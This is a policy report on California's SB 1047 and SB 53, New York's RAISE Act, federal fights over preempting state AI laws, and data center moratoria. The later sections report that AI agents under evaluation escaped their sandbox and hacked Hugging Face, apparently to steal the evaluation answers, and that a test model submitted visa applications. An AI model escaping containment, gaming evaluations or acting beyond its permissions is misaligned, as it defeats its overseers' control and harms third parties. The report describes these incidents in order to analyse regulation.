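Federal rules limit which chips American companies may sell to China, but Congress has passed no general law on how American companies build AI. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. In both states, supporters of safety rules said they wanted to restrain a few rich companies, and opponents replied that the rules would protect those companies from smaller competitors.

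### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that further trained, or fine-tuned, someone else's frontier model also fell under the bill if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million.

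Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protections against theft, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety plan. The plan would have had to explain how the company would test for "critical harm," meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, or a model committing crimes with little human supervision. The company could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

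The state attorney general could sue companies that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. A court could also award damages.

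The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in late August. Legislators had already removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### The "little tech" argument

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, popularized the phrase "little tech" for the small companies it thought regulation would crush. Investors argued that SB 1047's legal risk and paperwork would be easy for Google to bear but would ruin a start-up, so the bill would entrench the giants. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, feared that companies facing liability would stop publishing models, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

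The thresholds in the final text undercut most of the investors' argument. A start-up that trained a model for $20 million would have had no duties as a developer, and neither would one that spent $5 million adapting another company's model. From 2027 state officials could have changed the threshold for computing operations, but the bill fixed the minimum costs at $100 million and $10 million, adjusted only for inflation, so officials could not have extended the rules to cheap models. Europe's approval process for GM crops, by contrast, put university laboratories through much the same tests as Monsanto.

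The argument about open models is stronger. If Meta published a covered model and someone else spent less than $10 million fine-tuning it, the bill treated the result as a version of Meta's model. Before publishing, Meta would have had to take reasonable care to keep such versions from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that Meta controlled, which answered one common objection, but a cautious company could still have decided to stop publishing its best models. That would have hurt start-ups that built products on those models, even though the bill didn't cover them. Someone who fears catastrophe might accept this, because the bill would mainly have discouraged companies from publishing models that could help strangers kill many people.

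The companies that SB 1047 supposedly favored mostly opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. The Hill found start-ups divided. The large companies' opposition doesn't refute the charge that the bill would have entrenched them, because a company can dislike a rule that would hurt its smaller rivals more. But Google would have had less reason to oppose the bill if it had expected the bill to protect its position.

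### Governor Newsom's reasons

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

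Newsom mentioned the danger of "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but not start-ups, open models or China. His main complaint was that the bill left out small developers, whereas investors said it would burden them.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been his real ones. In the blog post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024), who supported the bill, rejects Newsom's explanation that it was not comprehensive enough and points to heavy lobbying and political calculation. Eight members of Congress from California had also urged a veto, calling the dangers "hypothetical," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. But at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in favor of the bill.

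One sign that the little tech argument carried some weight is that Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, to be one of three academics leading a working group on what California should do instead. The month before the veto, Li had written in Fortune that the bill would harm academia and "little tech," which were already at a disadvantage to the tech giants.

Senator Scott Wiener also appealed to resentment of Big Tech. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations."

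### What survived in SB 53

In a June 2025 report, Newsom's working group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify," under which companies would choose their own safety practices but disclose them. Wiener then rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report. Only seven members of the Assembly voted against it, and the Senate gave final approval by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

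*SB 53* (2025), an analysis the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators two days before the session's final votes, calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor." The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
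|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a duty to take reasonable care | Company must publish a plan and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No requirement |
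| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but the company must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raise the risk of disaster | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and mostly limited to events that cause harm |
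| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
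| CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups | State must plan it, if legislators fund the work | The same |

SB 53 also requires developers that train a model of this size but earn less than $500 million to report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. They need to publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

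### Whose objections changed the bill

The revenue threshold is the clearest response to the charge that AI safety laws entrench big companies. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million in September 2025. Newsom's working group had advised against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer can build a risky model. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model as powerful as Google's and avoid the heaviest duties. SB 1047 would have covered that start-up, because its threshold depended on what the model cost to train.

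Most of the other changes did nothing for small companies. In the same round of amendments, legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm. With a revenue threshold in place, they could have kept the audits and larger fines for the richest companies without costing start-ups anything. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

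The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns," and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. The working group's advice doesn't fully explain the changes, since its report had favored independent evaluation and legislators dropped the audits. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the law's narrow definition of who may report, and what they may report, to late bargaining with industry. Safety advocates therefore seem to have lost much more to ordinary lobbying by large companies than to the defense of little tech, though the veto made that lobbying effective, since Wiener needed Newsom's signature.

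### Who supported the laws

The coalition behind SB 53 had grown broad. The committee's list of supporters includes groups that worry about human extinction, such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as labor unions, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Tech Oversight California, which campaigns against the largest technology companies. Economic Security California Action, which works on economic inequality, was one of the bill's three sponsors.

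These allies got little that competed with safety. CalCompute would give researchers and start-ups some independence from the companies that own most of the computing power, and labor groups would fill three of the 14 seats on the body that plans it. But the project depends on money from the legislature. The bill's safety duties shrank because of its opponents, not because its allies wanted something else. With scrubbers in 1977, by contrast, environmentalists' allies wrote the details.

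SB 53 asked for much less than SB 1047 and followed a report that Newsom had commissioned, which better explains why he signed it than anger at Big Tech alone. Wiener had used similar arguments for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) treats SB 53 as a compromise among people who fear catastrophe, people more worried about present harms, and people who want faster development. Tran notes that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53.

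Anthropic also supported SB 53 more strongly than the stricter SB 1047. In 2024 Amodei said of SB 1047 that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs," as The Verge reported. In 2025 the company endorsed SB 53 and criticized the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates." It wrote to the legislature that SB 53 would formalize what it and many other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cutting back on safety. Anthropic benefits commercially from a rule that holds rivals to practices it already follows. The rule could still be worth having, because competition might otherwise push every company to do less on safety.

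### China in the argument

Opponents invoked competition with China against both California bills. The website that Andreessen Horowitz funded did so in 2024. Lehane (2025) did so for OpenAI in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and gain from inconsistent rules that burdened their American competitors, and he asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulation had slowed California's aerospace industry. He wanted the state to exempt small developers and to count any company as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency.

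Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule in place of parts of the state law, but only if the federal rule is at least as strict.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups used China to argue nearly the opposite about small companies. They pointed out that DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, had built a powerful model, and said the law should therefore depend on "model risk, not developer size." That would have extended the duties to smaller developers, including the start-ups that Lehane wanted to exempt. Neither argument stopped the bill. Newsom may have found the China argument less pressing because the bill mainly required disclosure.

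### New York's RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. The first version allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offenses. The final one allows up to $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California had also cut its fines tenfold.

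The rest of New York's law is also close to California's. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and requires large developers to register with a new state office. Neither state lets the public read the incident reports. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes passing them to other states through a system that financial regulators already use.

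New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state opened its registration website on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect in 2027. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws.

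### An escape that nobody had to report

SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents.

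State officials told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law covers loss of control when it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model deceiving its developer, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the hack, and the outside investigators it invited agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

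Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He is probably right, because that bill made a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of technical controls, reportable even if it did no damage. But the incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did. New York's law, like California's, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so a similar escape in 2027 might go unreported there too.

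*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation. Several of the people who wrote it have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for auditors (Washington Examiner, *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for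 national regulation*). Legislators had dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 a year earlier.

OpenAI's request for more regulation in California immediately revived the charge of entrenchment. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned a year earlier that early-stage teams often cannot absorb such costs. The effect on start-ups depends on whether the new duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, which OpenAI's request left open. If they do, they will fall on OpenAI itself and on Google, Anthropic and Meta, which can afford them.

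## The fight in Washington over barring state AI laws

While legislators in Sacramento and Albany were writing these laws, Republican leaders in Washington were trying to stop states from enforcing them. They argued that companies facing fifty sets of rules would lose the AI race to China. Their opponents appealed to states' rights, the protection of children and musicians, and anger at Big Tech. The opponents have kept preemption out of federal law, but they have not passed federal safety rules.

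### The ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, the budget bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI, without setting federal rules in their place. Transformer reports that opposition grew only after the House vote, because few people had noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said she would have voted no if she had known about the provision, and called it a violation of states' rights.

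Supporters of the ban argued that a company usually sells the same AI model in every state, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for the whole country. They also argued that a company that has to satisfy many legislatures will move more slowly than a Chinese rival that answers to one government. But since 2023, Chinese developers have had to pass a government security assessment before offering chatbots to the public.

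In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led the ban's defenders. Senate rules limit budget bills to matters of money, so he tied the ban to federal broadband funding.

The ban's opponents had little in common. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, favored light regulation but objected that her legislature had just passed a law protecting children from AI and would not meet again for two years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against copying musicians' voices, and said the ban would let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." Unions and left-wing Democrats such as Ed Markey opposed the ban too. So did Steve Bannon, who told The Wall Street Journal that "tech bros" could not go unregulated for a decade.

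Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, signed a letter that praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but rejected the ban on state AI laws. They accepted the nationalist goal without agreeing that states had to give up their powers to reach it.

Cruz and Blackburn then negotiated a compromise. The ban would last five years and exempt some laws, including protections for children and performers, provided those laws did not burden AI too heavily. Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and she abandoned the deal. Transformer names Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as three other Republicans who had rebelled. Those three and all 47 Democrats would have produced a 50–50 tie, which would have left the ban in the bill, so Blackburn gave opponents the 51st vote they needed to remove it. She and Maria Cantwell introduced an amendment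 to remove the ban, which passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of July 1.

The opposition was much smaller than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for the amendment once he had lost, and most Republicans wanted to move on and pass the budget.

It is hard to say how much anger at Big Tech affected the result. Blackburn had obtained exemptions for the groups she was defending and gave up the deal after populists protested, which suggests that their hostility to the companies mattered. But child-safety campaigners thought the condition about burdens made the exemptions nearly useless, so she may have decided that the deal would not protect children. State officials also had reason to defend their powers, whatever they thought of technology companies.

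Few of the ban's opponents talked about catastrophe, and their coalition had formed mostly around other concerns. But by defeating the ban they helped advocates who feared catastrophic risk, because it would have covered New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature had passed a few weeks earlier, and California's SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

### From the defense bill to the executive order

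Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump asked Congress to put a single federal standard in the annual defense bill (NDAA) or pass it separately, and warned that otherwise China would "easily catch us in the AI race." Hawley and other Republicans objected, and negotiators left preemption out of the bill. They also dropped the GAIN AI Act's limits on chip sales, although supporters of both proposals had appealed to rivalry with China.

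On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which said that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose part of their federal broadband money, which Cruz had also used as leverage.

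Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out the same week that a president cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces how EPIC responded to each later federal move. In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

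The pressure may have helped weaken Colorado's AI law. In 2024 the state passed the country's first broad law on AI discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any judge had decided the cases, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. But Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so Colorado might have weakened it anyway.

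### Is the race argument a way to defeat regulation?

The 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri of Peking University's School of Transnational Law, makes the general case against the argument. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety rules to gain an advantage over a rival. He argues that each government that does this gives the others a reason to follow, and all of them end up less safe.

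Abiri says the sacrifice of safety rests on three false promises. The first is a lasting lead, but the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a common measure shrank from about 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would give up safety permanently for an advantage that lasts months. The second is faster innovation, although clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is national security. Abiri thinks deregulation weakens it by giving adversaries better tools for disinformation, then by making biological weapons easier to build, and eventually by allowing companies to release systems nobody can control.

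Supporters of the race could use the first point for their own side, because even a small delay can change who is ahead when two competitors are nearly level. The second point supports clear rules, and a single national standard would be clearer than many state ones. Abiri's security argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. If an American company loses control of a dangerous system, Americans are in danger even if their country is ahead.

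The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, focuses on who benefits from the idea of an AI race with China. Its *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* (2023) describes how the race makes calls for regulation or antitrust action look like threats to the national interest. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which a photographer captured, contain an early example. If senators asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to say that this would strengthen Chinese companies. The institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that the industry had moved from asking government to stay out of its way to asking for active support.

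The history of preemption supports the claim that companies and politicians use the race with China to oppose AI rules, but it is weaker evidence that the argument works. In Congress, the argument failed to save the ten-year ban on state AI laws or to get preemption into the defense bill. Trump may not have needed persuading, since he had many other reasons to favor less regulation. The argument seems to have had the most influence where one person could act on it alone. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes a president who wants to "build faster, regulate less, beat China" and who could veto any serious federal rule.

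### National security as a reason for testing

The nationalist frame has also produced safety measures. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models (more than 10²⁶ operations) to tell the government about their training and safety test results. This was the first compulsory federal reporting on frontier AI. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

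The Trump administration kept some testing of AI models by presenting it as security. In June 2025 it renamed Biden's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center continued testing models with OpenAI and Anthropic.

A year later, on June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order gave agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency 60 days to design a framework under which companies would show their models to the government. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists evaluation of advanced AI alongside protecting American technology from foreign adversaries,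 though few Republicans would have defended the same evaluations as a precaution against rogue AI.

The executive order's process for working with the government on the security of more capable models is voluntary, however, according to Rosen and O'Brien in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*. An earlier draft asked for access to models 90 days before release, and the final order asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). So security arguments can justify testing to an administration that dislikes regulation, but this one has not used them to make testing compulsory.

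### Preemption in exchange for safety rules

Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in releasing a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as a compromise. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but would leave in place laws on how people use or deploy AI.

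In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53. The maximum fine would be $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The draft also required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

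Two groups that campaign on AI risk opposed this draft, though someone concerned only with catastrophe could reasonably have preferred it to the state laws it would have replaced. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Many House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, though three had helped release it.

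The objections had some merit. Three years is a long time in AI, and a federal agency under a president who opposes regulation might not enforce the new duties, although the draft would have let state attorneys general do so. But Steinhauser's complaint shows a drawback of an alliance. The draft would not have affected child-safety laws about the use of AI, yet his group still judged a bill about frontier models partly by what it did for children.

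Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers involving transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would keep states' rules for minors, for companies that deploy AI and for state purchasing, as well as laws that don't single out AI.

| Proposal | What states could not regulate | What it would have spared | What happened |
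|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Nearly all AI, for ten years | Mainly general laws that treat AI like other technology | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Nearly all AI, for five years | Some laws on children and performers | Blackburn abandoned it |
| Law requested by the December 2025 order | Whatever conflicted with a national standard | Child safety, data centers, state purchasing | Congress has not passed one |
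| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Development of AI models, for three years | Laws on using or deploying AI | Many House Democrats rejected it |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | Minors, deployers, state purchasing, general laws | Trahan proposed a rewrite in November |

Every proposal after the first attempt exempted laws protecting children. None exempted frontier safety laws, and the three areas in the FRONTIER Act make up most of what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover. Each exemption gives part of the opposing coalition less reason to fight. If this continues, safety advocates could lose parents, musicians and governors as allies once those groups have what they wanted. Trahan's rewrite would prevent that by letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

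### Why the coalition could block but not pass

Blocking a bill takes much less agreement than passing one. Paxton, Bannon and Markey could all vote or lobby against the ten-year ban for different reasons, without agreeing on what should replace it. When the ban failed, state laws stayed in force, which satisfied most of them. To pass a federal safety law, they would have had to agree on who must test what, who enforces the rules, and whether states may go further.

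Some arguments against barring state AI laws also work against a federal law. A person who opposed the ban because states should govern themselves has little reason to welcome a federal testing agency. The Republican governors wanted to keep their powers but also wanted "dominance" in AI, and Paxton wanted light rules. Few voters want to bar states from regulating AI, but that is little evidence of which federal rule they would accept.

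The rules of Congress also made passing a law harder than striking the ban, which needed only 51 votes in the budget fight. An ordinary bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, a place on the agenda in both chambers, and the president's signature. Any of these would have been difficult to get in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were themselves calling for a slower pace. According to Basu, House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed with David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, that the companies could slow down without Congress. Democrats wanted to act but disagreed about what to do. Even a narrower plan from Senate Republican leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which would have required companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, had not become law by December.

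Any coalition would have faced these obstacles, so the failure to pass federal rules is not good evidence that joining AI safety to anger at Big Tech was a mistake. The failure does show that the July 2025 victory was a poor predictor of how many votes a safety bill could get.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley, a leading critic of both China and Big Tech, has also supported strict safety rules. On September 29, 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Hawley said it would keep national security, civil liberties and workers' protections from taking second place to AI.

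The bill would create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Anyone developing a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train would have to join and supply whatever the program asked for, including the model's code, training data and weights. The department would run tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile governments or terrorists. A developer could not release such a model without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation.

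The department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system within about a year, and consider whether the government should take over some AI development if superintelligence seemed likely. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill goes further than SB 53, and it does not preempt state laws. It is a safety measure in the strict sense because it imposes duties on American developers before release. Hawley's demands therefore go beyond the grievances he talks about most. He attacks a "rich elite" and leads inquiries into children's chatbots, but by September 2026 he was also investigating AI's existential risk. An alliance with a senator like him need not replace safety demands with other grievances.

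Congress has not passed the bill, though, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Participants in Engagious's focus groups did respond well to the idea of Energy Department testing.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's own answer to fears about AI came after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and company leaders called for restraint. On September 29, Trump met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with four layers of safety controls. Trump called it self-policing and "morally binding," according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’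 executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others, including FTC head Andrew Ferguson. Vance, Sacks and the defense and Treasury secretaries are also members. The group must report on AI's risks, its opportunities and the government's responsibilities (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

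The task force's charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes two steps. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability." Emil Michael, a defense official, will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other failures. The leaders also told companies that they would not tolerate late reports. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

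Safety advocates have asked for much of this. "Model control" is close to their main fear, and a warning system that covered incidents without injuries would catch events like the OpenAI escape, which California's law missed. But participants at the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules, and the accord carries no legal penalty. A company that hides an incident risks the administration's anger, and how much that matters depends on how the president feels about the company.

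The escapes and the warnings from executives explain the task force's creation better than the nationalist frame does, since Trump had been talking about beating China for years without creating one. But the frame did shape its mission. Trump said the task force would help to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence."

### What the president means by superintelligence

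Trump now calls all AI "super intelligence," the safety movement's most alarming term. At the United Nations on September 22, he said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology, as quoted in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also promised to encourage AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) confirms that he signed an order a week later to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents.

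In October, Trump called people who kept saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy, though his order binds only federal agencies, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*. On November 6, the celebrity news site RadarOnline reported that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and ready to work with states that wanted to expand it (Previty, 2026, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*). On November 29, he said the term "Super Intelligence" would become mandatory in the United States, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence' Will Be Mandatory for Use in US*, 2026).

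Trump may not have been endorsing machines that far exceed human ability. But if the new usage of "superintelligence" spreads, a proposal to ban it will sound to many people like a proposal to ban chatbots, and the ban's supporters will have to keep explaining the difference.

Democrats take control of the House in January, and Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act is the leading proposal there. In her November 19 summary, she calls for "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, for example, it would override California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. A state law with stricter reporting but weaker audits would be harder to judge, and Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would have to decide which laws count as more protective. A floor would also deny companies the single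 national rule they wanted from preemption, and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

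## Data center bans and the 2026 midterm elections

People angry at technology companies have won far more in the towns where the companies want to build than in Congress. Data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, need land, electricity and local permits, which gives residents a chance to stop them. In the November 2026 elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and the industry lost 40 of them. Earlier that year, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, tried to use the same anger to pass a national law that would also address catastrophic risk.

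### What the moratorium bill would do

Sanders announced the bill on March 25, 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers across the country from the day it became law. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale," and any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling. The second test would keep a company from avoiding the moratorium by calling its building an ordinary data center.

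Existing data centers could keep running, and developers could keep training models on the chips they had. How much they could do would depend on what counts as an upgrade, which the bill does not define. Its definition of a data center includes the equipment inside, so a court might treat replacing old chips with faster ones as an upgrade.

The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured that:

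- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and that spread the companies' wealth
- new data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs and need the consent of nearby communities

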